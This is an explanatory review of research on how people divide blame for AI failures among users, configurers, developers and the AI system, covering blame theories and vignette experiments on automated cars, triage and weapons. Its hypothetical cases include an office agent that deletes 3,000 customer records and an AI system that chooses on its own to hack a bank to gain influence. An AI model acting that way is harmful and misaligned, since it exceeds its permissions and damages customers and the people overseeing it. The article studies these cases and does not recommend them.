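# How people assign blame for AI failures among users, configurers and the AI system

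## What does it mean to blame someone for an AI failure, and who are the candidates?

When work done by or with an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes wrong, people divide the blame among those who used the system, those who set it up or built it, and often the system itself. Blame here means a judgment that a party did wrong in causing a harm. Psychologists have long studied how people blame one another, and in the past decade or so experimenters have also studied how people blame machines. There is much more evidence on who gets blamed than on what effects the blame has.

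### One failure, six candidates

In an invented case, a wholesaler of garden tools uses an office agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software. A sales assistant asks it to tidy up the customer list. The agent treats everyone who has not ordered for a year as clutter and deletes 3,000 records, including their warranties. A week later, one of those customers has a broken hedge trimmer and cannot prove that it is still under warranty.

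There are six candidates for blame, including the AI agent itself. The developer is the organisation that built the AI system. The deployer, here the wholesaler, puts the system into service. The configurer sets the system's instructions, permissions, tools and checks before use. At the wholesaler, this is a technician who gave the agent permission to delete records and, because the approval requests annoyed staff, switched off the step where a human approves each deletion. The user, here the sales assistant, gives the system a task or acts on its output. The injured person is the customer with the broken trimmer, and even she could bear some blame because she threw away her receipt.

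One person can hold two of these roles. The owner of a small firm might both set the permissions and type the request, making them configurer and user. The same principle appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave. An "operator", who builds a product on Claude, can also be its user, and Claude should treat that person according to their role in the conversation. The developer and deployer can also be the same company. Where they are separate, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who had mock jurors divide the fault for AI-related harms, regard the split of fault between them as mostly a matter for their contract.

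With so many parties involved, nearly everyone can blame someone else. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* describes a similar case, in which an agent makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The deployer could have required explicit approval, the user could have not let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. In the worst case, the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

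### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for the lost records can mean several things, and the answers differ.

Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's action brought about the outcome, whether or not the action was wrong. The agent deleted the records, but they would still exist without the assistant's request or the technician's settings, and the agent would not exist without the developer. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison, which kills her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but few people would condemn her for them.

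Blame requires that further step. The technician removed a safeguard for convenience, which looks like wrongdoing. The assistant's vague wording may or may not look like wrongdoing.

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The wholesaler's director, who never touched the settings, still owes the customer an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener defends a moral version of the duty to explain with the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but the parents may demand an account of what happened, and it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. Writers use the word differently, and Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls someone "accountable" if they can justly be praised or blamed.

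Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can arise without wrongdoing. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) gives the example of a food-plant manager whom the law holds responsible for tainted meat although he followed every safety precaution. Whether the wholesaler must compensate the customer depends on local law and the contract. The agent does not have to pay under American tort law, which, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, does not recognise an AI system as a legal person.

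### How people arrive at blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the judgment as a series of questions, called the Path Model. An observer first notices that something has violated a norm, in this case the loss of records that should still exist. The observer then asks whether a person or group caused it. If lightning had destroyed the disk, people might be angry or sad, but they would have no one to blame and the process would stop. If someone did cause the loss, the observer asks whether they did it intentionally, and the next question depends on the answer.

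If the act was intentional, the amount of blame depends on the party's reasons. A technician who wiped the records to hide a theft would be blamed heavily, while one who wiped them to keep an intruder from copying them would be blamed little. If the act was unintentional, the observer considers whether the party should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether it could have foreseen and prevented it (capacity), and blames the party only if both are true. Observers usually settle obligation first because they can often infer a duty from a job title, whereas capacity depends on what the party knew and which tools and opportunities it had.

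Nobody at the wholesaler meant to lose the records, so an observer would take the unintentional path for all the humans. With the facts as given, the answers might run like this:

| Party | Part in causing the loss | Obligation to prevent it | Capacity to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Typed a vague request | Weak, if nobody had warned her that the agent could delete | Could have asked for less, but could hardly foresee the result |
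| Configurer | Gave the right to delete and switched off approval | Strong, since safe settings are his job | High: one setting would have done it |
| Deployer | Ran the agent without a backup | Strong towards its customers | High: a nightly copy of the list |
| Developer | Built an agent that deletes when asked to tidy | Real, but open to dispute | Depends on whether testing would have exposed the habit |
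| Injured person | Threw away her receipt | Slight | Could have kept it, but could not have saved the records |

The agent fits the scheme less easily. An observer who thinks it chose deletion as a means to a tidy list may take the intentional path and ask what its reasons were, while someone who regards it as a complicated filing tool will not ask about reasons. For Malle and colleagues, a party is open to blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to fit them, which is why infants are largely not blamed. People disagree about whether an AI system meets that condition, and this disagreement causes much of the conflict between experimental results.

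The evidence for the model is uneven. Many studies, in children as well as adults, support the roles of intention and foreseeability. Few support the role of obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the duty is beyond doubt. This gap matters for AI failures, where people often dispute how far a configurer's or developer's duty extends. But Nguyen and colleagues turned the model's factors into yes-or-no questions for their mock jurors, and the answers reliably predicted which human or corporate party the jurors faulted more.

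Alicke works with similar ingredients, arranged around the idea of control. His culpable control model has three kinds:

- Volitional behaviour control links mind and behaviour: did the person act freely and on purpose?
- Causal control links behaviour and consequence: how much did this particular act contribute to the harm?
- Volitional outcome control links mind and consequence: did the person want or foresee the harm, and did it come about as expected?

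All three kinds of control come in degrees. The technician chose his settings freely, so his behaviour control is high. His causal control is moderate, since the loss also depended on the assistant's request and how the agent interpreted it. His outcome control is low, assuming he neither wanted nor foresaw the deletion. The assistant chose her words just as freely, but they would not have deleted anything on their own.

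Alicke differs from most other theorists in what he thinks observers do with this information. In his account, they immediately like or dislike the event and the people in it, and a negative reaction leads to what he calls blame validation: they exaggerate the disliked person's control, accept weaker evidence, or look for facts that support the blame they already favour. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) reports an earlier set of experiments about a speeding driver who has an accident. Participants named the driver as its primary cause more often when he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. By the same logic, colleagues may see the technician as more of a cause if he switched off the approvals to get to a football match than if he did it to clear a backlog of urgent orders, even though the settings would be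 identical.

Knowledge, like dislike, can raise a causal rating. The three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* compared people who did exactly the same thing, with or without knowledge relevant to the outcome. Participants rated the knowledgeable people as more causal, even without bad intent or immorality, because it was easier to imagine how they could have prevented the outcome. A technician who understands the permissions is subject to this effect in a way that the assistant is not. Survey answers about causes may therefore partly reflect blame and hindsight.

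The two models differ on how people respond to evidence. Under the Path Model, a clear record of who had which duty should shift the blame. Under Alicke's model, people who already suspect the technician will tend to read the same record against him. Malle and colleagues accept that emotion and bias can affect blame, but think they are kept in check when people blame someone in public, because they have to give grounds that others can test against the facts.

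Both models mostly describe an observer who had no part in the event. The sales assistant and the technician both contributed to the failure they are judging, which introduces self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and to blame failure on something or someone else. She may say that the agent ignored common sense, and he may say that nobody should type a request like hers. But not everyone shifts blame this way. Malle and colleagues note that victims of severe accidents and assaults often blame themselves because they believe they could have prevented what happened.

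### Is there always someone to blame?

Some philosophers think an AI failure can leave no proper target for blame. This is called a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator through the operating manual, so the operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This division no longer works when the machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own parameters since it left the factory, so its maker could not have predicted the delay, and nobody had enough control to be fairly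 held responsible.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce the argument for responsibility gaps to two premises. The first is that autonomous, self-learning systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do. The second is that in some situations no human can justly be held responsible for what the system does. If both are true, there are some harms for which no one can justly be held responsible.

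Most of the dispute is over the premise about humans, and the main reply is that somebody usually had a duty to prevent the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and hits a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. People who deploy an autonomous system are in a comparable position because they know, or ought to know, what kinds of mistake it could make, even though they cannot tell which one it will make. Königs adds that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice in the people around it, so a responsibility gap could exist only where everyone took due care. He challenges those who believe in the gap to describe such a case.

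The wholesaler's loss was foreseeable, because anyone who lets an agent delete records can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. The case would be harder if the technician had kept the approval step, tested the agent and made backups, and the agent had then destroyed the records in a way that no one had reason to expect. The reply does not cover this case, and the chapter itself concedes that unforeseeable consequences may leave a gap. Kiener would still say that many people owe the customer an answer, since they had a duty to guard against such harm and played a part in causing it. But on his account a person can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care, so his "abundance" of responsibility does not provide anyone to blame.

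Ordinary people may assign blame regardless of who deserves it. Kneer and Christen found that participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold an autonomous weapon morally responsible.

### How researchers measure blame

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers vary the details of a short story and ask participants to judge the parties in it. The form of the question affects the result.

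One way to measure blame is to rate each party on its own scale. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to generate money, which the system does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, with separate scales for causality and foreseeability. The AI system averaged 78.4 for blame and the user 45. These ratings can add up to more than 100 because a participant can consider both parties very blameworthy.

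The other method makes participants split a fixed total. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, so any point added for one party had to come from another. Converted into shares, ratings of 78.4 for the AI system and 45 for the user become about 64% and 36%. If a developer were added with a rating of 60 and the other ratings stayed the same, the AI system's share would drop to about 43% and the user's to about 25%, although nobody blamed either of them less. A party's share can therefore fall because people blame it less, or only because there are more parties to blame. Separate scales avoid this problem, but they cannot show who would bear the cost if the total were fixed, as when a court divides damages.

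Some studies also word their questions too differently for their numbers to be compared on one scale. Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility in separate questions, partly to make participants distinguish the two. Nguyen and colleagues asked about "legally relevant fault", after training participants in what the phrase means.

It is also unclear whether judgments about invented stories predict what people do after a real failure. In a vignette the facts are settled. Carro and Lagnado spelled out each party's contribution to keep ambiguity low, whereas the wholesaler would first have to discover that someone had switched off the approvals. Participants also have nothing at stake when they move a slider to 80 for the technician, while the sales assistant who blames him aloud has to go on working with him and may face questions about her own request.

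Malle and colleagues make a related distinction between blame as a private judgment and as a public act. Private blame depends on what a person believes about cause, intention and duty. Whether the person expresses it also depends on goals, roles, social norms and whether they can give reasons for it. A slider rating in an anonymous survey comes close to the private judgment. Complaints, dismissals and lawsuits are public acts, and so is the decision to say nothing. The distinction is a reason to expect people's ratings to differ from their conduct, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

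## When a person and a machine both err, which one do observers blame?

Most experiments on this question are about cars, where the roles are easy to describe because one driver steers and a second may be able to take over. The participants judge as outsiders, so they have no fault of their own to excuse. Their answers depend heavily on how the scenario divides the driving, and several results seem to contradict each other.

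### Two drivers in one car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote stories about cars with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. The primary driver steers, while the secondary driver watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes an error. Tesla's Autopilot resembles a machine primary driver with a human secondary driver, and Toyota's Guardian resembles the reverse.

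In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver errs. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both err. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers pooled the two ratings. When the driver was a machine, they asked about either the car or the company that designed it, and pooled those answers too.

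When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, with 786 people, blame ratings were about 64 points higher for the driver who erred than for the one who did not. Whether the driver who erred was human or machine made no reliable difference.

When both erred, observers gave the human a blame rating about 17 points higher than the machine's, mostly because the machine's rating fell when it shared the car with a human. The machine was rated 68 in a car with two machine drivers, 57.2 when it drove while a human watched, and 53.4 when it watched while a human drove, although it behaved the same way each time. In the second study, the machine's rating fell from 75.6 in a fully automated car to 59.5 and 48.5 in the two shared arrangements.

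The gap also appeared when the human was driving and the machine had the duty to watch, so the human's duty to supervise can't fully explain it. Awad and colleagues leave the cause open, but they point out that people generally prefer to explain an event by someone's voluntary act rather than by a physical cause. If observers think of a machine driver as partly a physical cause, they would find the human's error a better explanation.

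The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In a fourth study, 375 people read stories made to look like newspaper articles and blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. When a fifth study repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap shrank to 2.6 points, though the human still received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups. A gap that small is weak support for Awad and colleagues' fear that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly when both drivers err. They compare this to the years before the 1960s, when American car makers escaped most liability for injured occupants because people blamed crashes on bad driving.

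They also see the pattern in two real crashes. In 2016 neither a Tesla's Autopilot nor its driver braked for a lorry, and the driver died. Press coverage focused on him and included a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car and its backup driver both failed to brake in time for a pedestrian, and the coverage focused on the driver's distraction. Two crashes cannot show how the public usually reacts, but both involved a missed intervention.

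### One driver, one mistake

In two studies by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, participants blamed a machine driving alone more than a human driving alone for the same mistakes, although the difference was inconclusive for simple situations in the second study. Each participant saw a set of crashes in which the driver was always human or always a machine. The first study had 198 participants and used simple and complex traffic situations. The second had 317 and added novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

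The situation mattered far more than who was driving. In the second study, the average blame per crash was about 73 points in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. People excused both humans and machines for failing at something hard, but they excused machines less.

Participants thought the machine more likely than the human to make a mistake, and they rated the same situations as more difficult for it. Their harsher judgment of the machine therefore probably does not come from expecting it to drive better. Under the Path Model, a driver with less capacity to avoid a crash should receive less blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard regardless of what they think machines can do, because they want a car to be very safe before it is allowed to drive them. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more,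 which fits this idea, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues found a similar bias in cars with partial automation, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). When the automation caused the crash, participants assigned more blame to it and its manufacturer than when a human driver caused the crash. They also wanted more compensation for the victim and judged the crash more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. This is hard to reconcile with the bad-intervention cases in Awad and colleagues' study, where an error by the machine alone drew about as much blame as an error by the human alone.

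People may blame machines more than humans partly because they lack information about what happened. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a collision at a busy intersection. The car was either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car, and the researchers deliberately left it unclear in the opening story what had happened. At this stage, participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8.

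Participants then learned five facts: whether the driver (human or machine) wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could foresee it, could prevent it, and tried to prevent it. The researchers randomly set each fact to yes or no. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the gap between human and machine disappeared. Participants used the facts similarly for both, except that intention raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car.

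This experiment added a new factor, effort to prevent the crash, which reduced blame more than any other fact relevant to an unintended crash. It reduced blame most when the driver was capable or the crash was unforeseeable. Contrary to expectation, participants blamed less capable drivers 4.6 points more. The researchers suspect this was because their wording described how well the driver drove in general, not whether the driver could have avoided this crash.

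The lowest average blame rating for any combination, 42.8, was for a human driver who neither wanted nor intended the crash, could not foresee it, drove well and tried to avoid it. Such a driver has done nothing wrong under the Path Model, so participants either doubted the facts or blamed the driver for the outcome itself. The random design also produced odd stories, such as a driver who caused a crash on purpose while trying to prevent it, which may have made participants doubt the facts.

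Participants blamed the human and automated drivers equally, but they blamed the other parties more when the taxi drove itself. The company that ran the self-driving taxi received 68.4 points of blame, compared with 34.8 for the company that ran the human-driven one. The self-driving taxi's programmer received 70.9 points, more than three times the 21.1 for the human driver's instructor. The injured person in the other car also received slightly more blame when the taxi had no human driver, at 26.3 points compared with 20.9.

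### A human who could have taken over

Many partly automated cars drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle, and then signal the driver to take over at once. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) described this situation to 250 people. In each story, the car has driven well for a long time, the signal comes in an emergency, and the driver fails to take control. Fifty people read about a driver who was paying full attention. The rest read about a driver who was distracted, briefly or for longer, either because the driver chose to use the entertainment system or because the driver's mind wandered to something like dinner.

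Participants held the driver mainly responsible in every version. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift any responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. They rated a distracted driver about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, and it made no significant difference whether the distraction was deliberate.

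Beckers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to hold the driver mainly responsible, because research on human attention shows that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Participants' judgment could be defended on the grounds that the driver had a duty to stay ready, just as a driver with epilepsy has a duty not to drive. That argument is stronger for a driver who chose to read the news at the wheel than for one whose mind wandered. It is weakest for the attentive driver, whom participants also held mainly responsible.

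Observers can blame a person more for a machine's mistake if the person had the option to take over, even if nobody could have used it in time. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) compared autonomous machines with and without a manual mode. In one experiment, summarised in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Those told that the car had a manual mode condemned its owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than those told that it had none. The researchers found the same shift in stories about a surgical robot, an AI system that reads X-rays and an automated investment planner.

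A further experiment with 454 Americans offers two reasons. When there was a manual mode, participants saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and could more easily imagine how the human could have prevented it. But in the car story with a manual mode, the owner had also chosen not to use it, so participants may have been reacting to that choice as well as to the mode being available.

Formal permission to intervene had a similar effect in a hospital scenario. The first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, asked 260 people about a case in which an AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. A nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about as responsible when she could have stepped in as when she had approved the decision,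 and much less responsible when she had no control. The responsibility they assigned to the AI system hardly changed across the three cases. By the same reasoning, observers would blame the sales assistant at the wholesaler more if the software had shown her a button to stop the deletion, even if she had only a few seconds to press it.

### Independent machines, assistants and weapons

In all these cases of shared control, one party could correct the other. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases where neither could. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm on the road, in medicine or in a military operation. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and the effect was the same size for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they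 blamed the other, whichever was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see the machines as autonomous.

People can also hold an AI system responsible when it only gives warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had right of way. The driver's AI assistant, which communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, was either switched off or active. The cars crashed in some versions but not in others. Participants rated each party's responsibility on a scale from −100 (completely disagree that the party is responsible) to 100 (completely agree).

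After a crash, participants rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and they rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the active assistant 137 points more responsible than the inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. Participants therefore gave the assistant much more credit than blame. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool throughout.

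In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI assistant with a warning device that did not use AI. They found no statistically significant sharing of responsibility after a crash and conclude that the presence of AI causes the sharing. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for the assistant than for the driver. The driver's rating still differed by 17 points depending on whether the ordinary device was on, which is not very far from the 28-point difference with the AI assistant. The follow-up was also half the size of the original crash experiment.

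In military cases, observers can also blame the commander. Kneer and Christen asked 307 participants to read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot, either an experienced human or an autonomous AI system, instead bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Participants considered the bombing equally wrong in both cases. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.89 standard deviations on average, which is a large effect. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI system, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average responsibility assigned across the pilot and the general hardly changed.

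Participants seem to have moved responsibility from the machine to the person who sent it. But they held the general who sent the AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot who did the same thing, so an officer who uses a machine does not take on all the blame a human subordinate would have received.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, by absorbing the blame, protects the reputation of the technology.

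One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and removed the usual protection against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. His colleague tried to correct this, but neither man could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

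French investigators named several causes, including how the systems gave feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. CNN waited until the second half of one report to say that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

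The experiments support the idea that people blame an operator beyond what that person could control. The closest evidence comes from Beckers and colleagues, who measured both how able participants thought the driver was and how responsible they held the driver. Arnestad and colleagues show that the presence of a manual mode can lead people to blame someone who had no time to use it. The experiments give less support to the idea that people see the technology as faultless. In the experiments of Awad and colleagues, machines that shared control still scored around 50 or 60 points out of 100, and Arnestad's participants held the manufacturer more liable than the car's owner even when the car had a manual mode.

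The effect also seems to occur only when the operator appears able to act. Participants largely excused the nurse who had no control over the triage system. Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, fits this pattern. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the machine to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign of the overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer.

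Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and their coverage, so it cannot show how often operators become crumple zones. Unlike the vignettes, it does include the order in which news comes out, since people who read about a real crash may hear about the pilots long before they hear about the sensors.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in what the experiments compared explain some of the conflict. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine in one crash with a human in another, while Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine in the same crash. People can blame a lone machine more than a lone human and still blame the machine less when a human has also erred.

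The power to override explains another part of the difference in blame. Beckers's participants held the driver far more responsible than the manufacturer, while Arnestad's held the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The car in Beckers's study asked the driver to take over, so the driver had a clear task and failed to do it. The car in Arnestad's study was fully autonomous and made no such request, so its owner at most failed to use an option to override it.

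The studies also used different measures. Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility broadly, including legal and causal responsibility and the duties of a role. A participant who thought the driver had a legal duty to stay alert could give a high rating without assigning much moral blame. Longin and colleagues used a 200-point scale, so their 47-point rise corresponds to about 24 points on the usual 100-point scale.

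It is less clear why Awad and colleagues found that observers blamed the human more when both parties erred, while Meier and colleagues did not. Meier's stories involved no supervision, which may explain the difference. But the gap in blame was only 2.6 points in Awad's representative sample, and Meier's studies, which averaged about 200 people each, could easily have missed an effect of that size.

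| Study | Control | Could the human override? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Shared | Yes, when the machine drove | Blame and causal responsibility, pooled | Human blamed more if both erred |
| Franklin and colleagues | Separate: one driver per car | No second driver | Blame | Machine blamed more |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Separate: one driver per car | No second driver | Blame, before and after details | Machine blamed more at first, then no difference |
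| Beckers and colleagues | Machine, then human on request | Yes, but with little time | Responsibility in a broad sense | Driver far more responsible |
| Arnestad and colleagues | Machine | Varied | Blame and liability | Manual mode raised the human's blame |
| Meier and colleagues | Separate: both acted independently | No | Blame and causal responsibility | No difference between human and machine |
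| Longin and colleagues | Human, with warnings from AI | Yes, the human drove | Agreement that each party was responsible | Driver more responsible after a crash |
| Kneer and Christen | Pilot, sent by a general | Not specified | Moral responsibility | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot, general more |

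## What makes people assign more blame to the AI system itself?

In the car experiments, how much people blamed the machine depended largely on how it shared the driving with a human. Other researchers have varied how much the AI system decides on its own, how much of a mind it seems to have, and whether it explains its output. People usually blame the system more when it decides more on its own or seems to have more of a mind. Explanations reduced blame for the system in one experiment but not in the next.

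### Autonomy and the choice of a crime

Carro and Lagnado tested the effect of autonomy with variations on their story about hacked bank accounts. In the basic version, participants blamed the AI system more than the user, Henry Brown. They also saw it as more of a cause (80 points against 42) and thought it better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38). Of their written explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy, and 18% the breaking of a norm. The AI system was also the last link in the causal chain, and people tend to see whatever is closest to an outcome as its main cause.

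To separate some of these explanations, Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 people one of three versions:

- Brown tells the AI system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he chooses both the goal and the means.
- Brown asks only for money, and the AI system chooses the means.
- Brown only mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign. The AI system concludes that money would increase its own influence on society and hacks the bank, so it chooses both the goal and the means.

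The AI system's average blame rose from about 47 when Brown chose everything to about 74 when the system chose the means, and it was 73 when the system also chose the goal. Across the same three conditions, Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 and then to 49.

The ratings fit best with the idea that people blame whoever decided to commit the crime, which was Brown in one version and the AI system in the other two. Closeness to the outcome cannot explain the difference, because the AI system did the hacking in every version. Autonomy is not a complete explanation either, because participants blamed an AI system that pursued its own influence and one that was looking for a way to carry out a request equally, although the first is more autonomous. With just over 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small rise in blame between these two, but it would probably have detected another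 27-point rise.

Brown's character may also have contributed. The story calls him "malicious" only in the version where he orders the hacking. Under Alicke's model, disliking Brown could lead people to blame him more regardless of what the AI system did, and it might lead them to blame the AI system less by comparison.

Participants also rated the AI system's foresight higher when it chose the hacking itself (69) than when it followed Brown's order (52), although it carried out the same kind of hack. They may have pictured the system as a planner when it made the choice and as a simple tool when it followed the order. Or they may have first decided whom to blame and then adjusted their view of what that party knew, as Alicke would predict.

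### The same act by a human and by an AI system

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 people. Now the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Combined with the earlier ratings, the results give the average blame for a human and an AI system that did the same thing:

| Act | Blame when a human does it | Blame when an AI system does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
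| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other for money, without saying how | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank and does it | 94 | 74 |

The human received more blame than the AI system for every act. The difference was largest for following an order (40 points) and smallest for choosing the crime (20 points). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order, so a human who obeys seems to share the intention behind it, while an AI system seems to have had less choice.

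The comparison has weaknesses. The human and AI ratings in each row come from different groups of people, and two of the swapped stories are hard to believe because the AI system wants the money to launch its own political campaign.

The result is also the opposite of what Franklin and colleagues found for driving, where people blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistakes. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that robbing a bank is deliberate, whereas the crashes were failures of skill. People may expect a machine to do its job well but doubt that it can intend to do wrong.

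### Dividing the AI system into parts

The way a story describes an AI system can also change how much people blame its user. In another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, 160 people read about an AI system with two parts. A language model interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. When Brown, the user, asked only for money, participants gave him an average of 28 points of blame, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI system as a single unit. The language model received 70 points and the tool 79, both close to the 74 for the undivided system.

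Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame another party without blaming Brown less. They also blamed Brown less when the story included a careless developer. But when Brown had ordered the hacking, dividing the AI system did not lower his blame, which was 93.

The drop from 50 to 28 points probably overstates the effect, because only the story with the undivided system mentioned Brown's political campaign. A fairer comparison is with the original 50 participants, who did not read about a campaign either and gave Brown 45 points. That gives a drop of 17 points, though the researchers still recruited the two groups separately.

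Carro and Lagnado also report that people rated the AI system as less of a cause when it was divided into two parts, at 68.7 instead of 79.5. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average for both parts is 73.5, so the drop is about half as large.

If the effect is real, the wording of an incident report could affect how people assign blame. Suppose colleagues read in the wholesaler's report on the lost records that a language model misread the request and a database tool then deleted the rows. They might blame the sales assistant less than if they had read "the agent deleted the records", although they would know no more about what she did.

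### Autonomy without a crime

In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan studied more ordinary failures. They asked 164 people about robots' errors in 18 invented scenarios, according to the online magazine Inverse. Participants put more of the blame on the robot when they read that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, according to a release from NC State, the researchers' university. In the release, Gillan asks whether employers will want robots that can take the blame for errors, since this could make it harder to hold employees accountable. The experiment did not test this effect on accountability.

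In experiments reported in *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed the machine in an accident more when it was called an "autonomous robot" than when it was called a "machine". They also thought the robot had more agency, meaning more ability to plan and act. In a further experiment about a civilian's death, people saw more agency in a sophisticated military robot than in a simpler one and blamed it more too. In all these experiments, they blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about the same amount whichever machine was involved.

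Autonomy can increase credit as well as blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more of both when it behaved autonomously, even if its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. An autonomous machine may therefore seem more responsible for an outcome in general, not only for the decisions that led to it.

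### How much mind people see in AI systems

Mind perception is the extent to which people think something can plan and control itself (agency) or feel things such as pain and pleasure (experience). Many theories hold that people can only blame something with a mind. If so, people should assign more blame to AI systems that seem to have more agency or experience.

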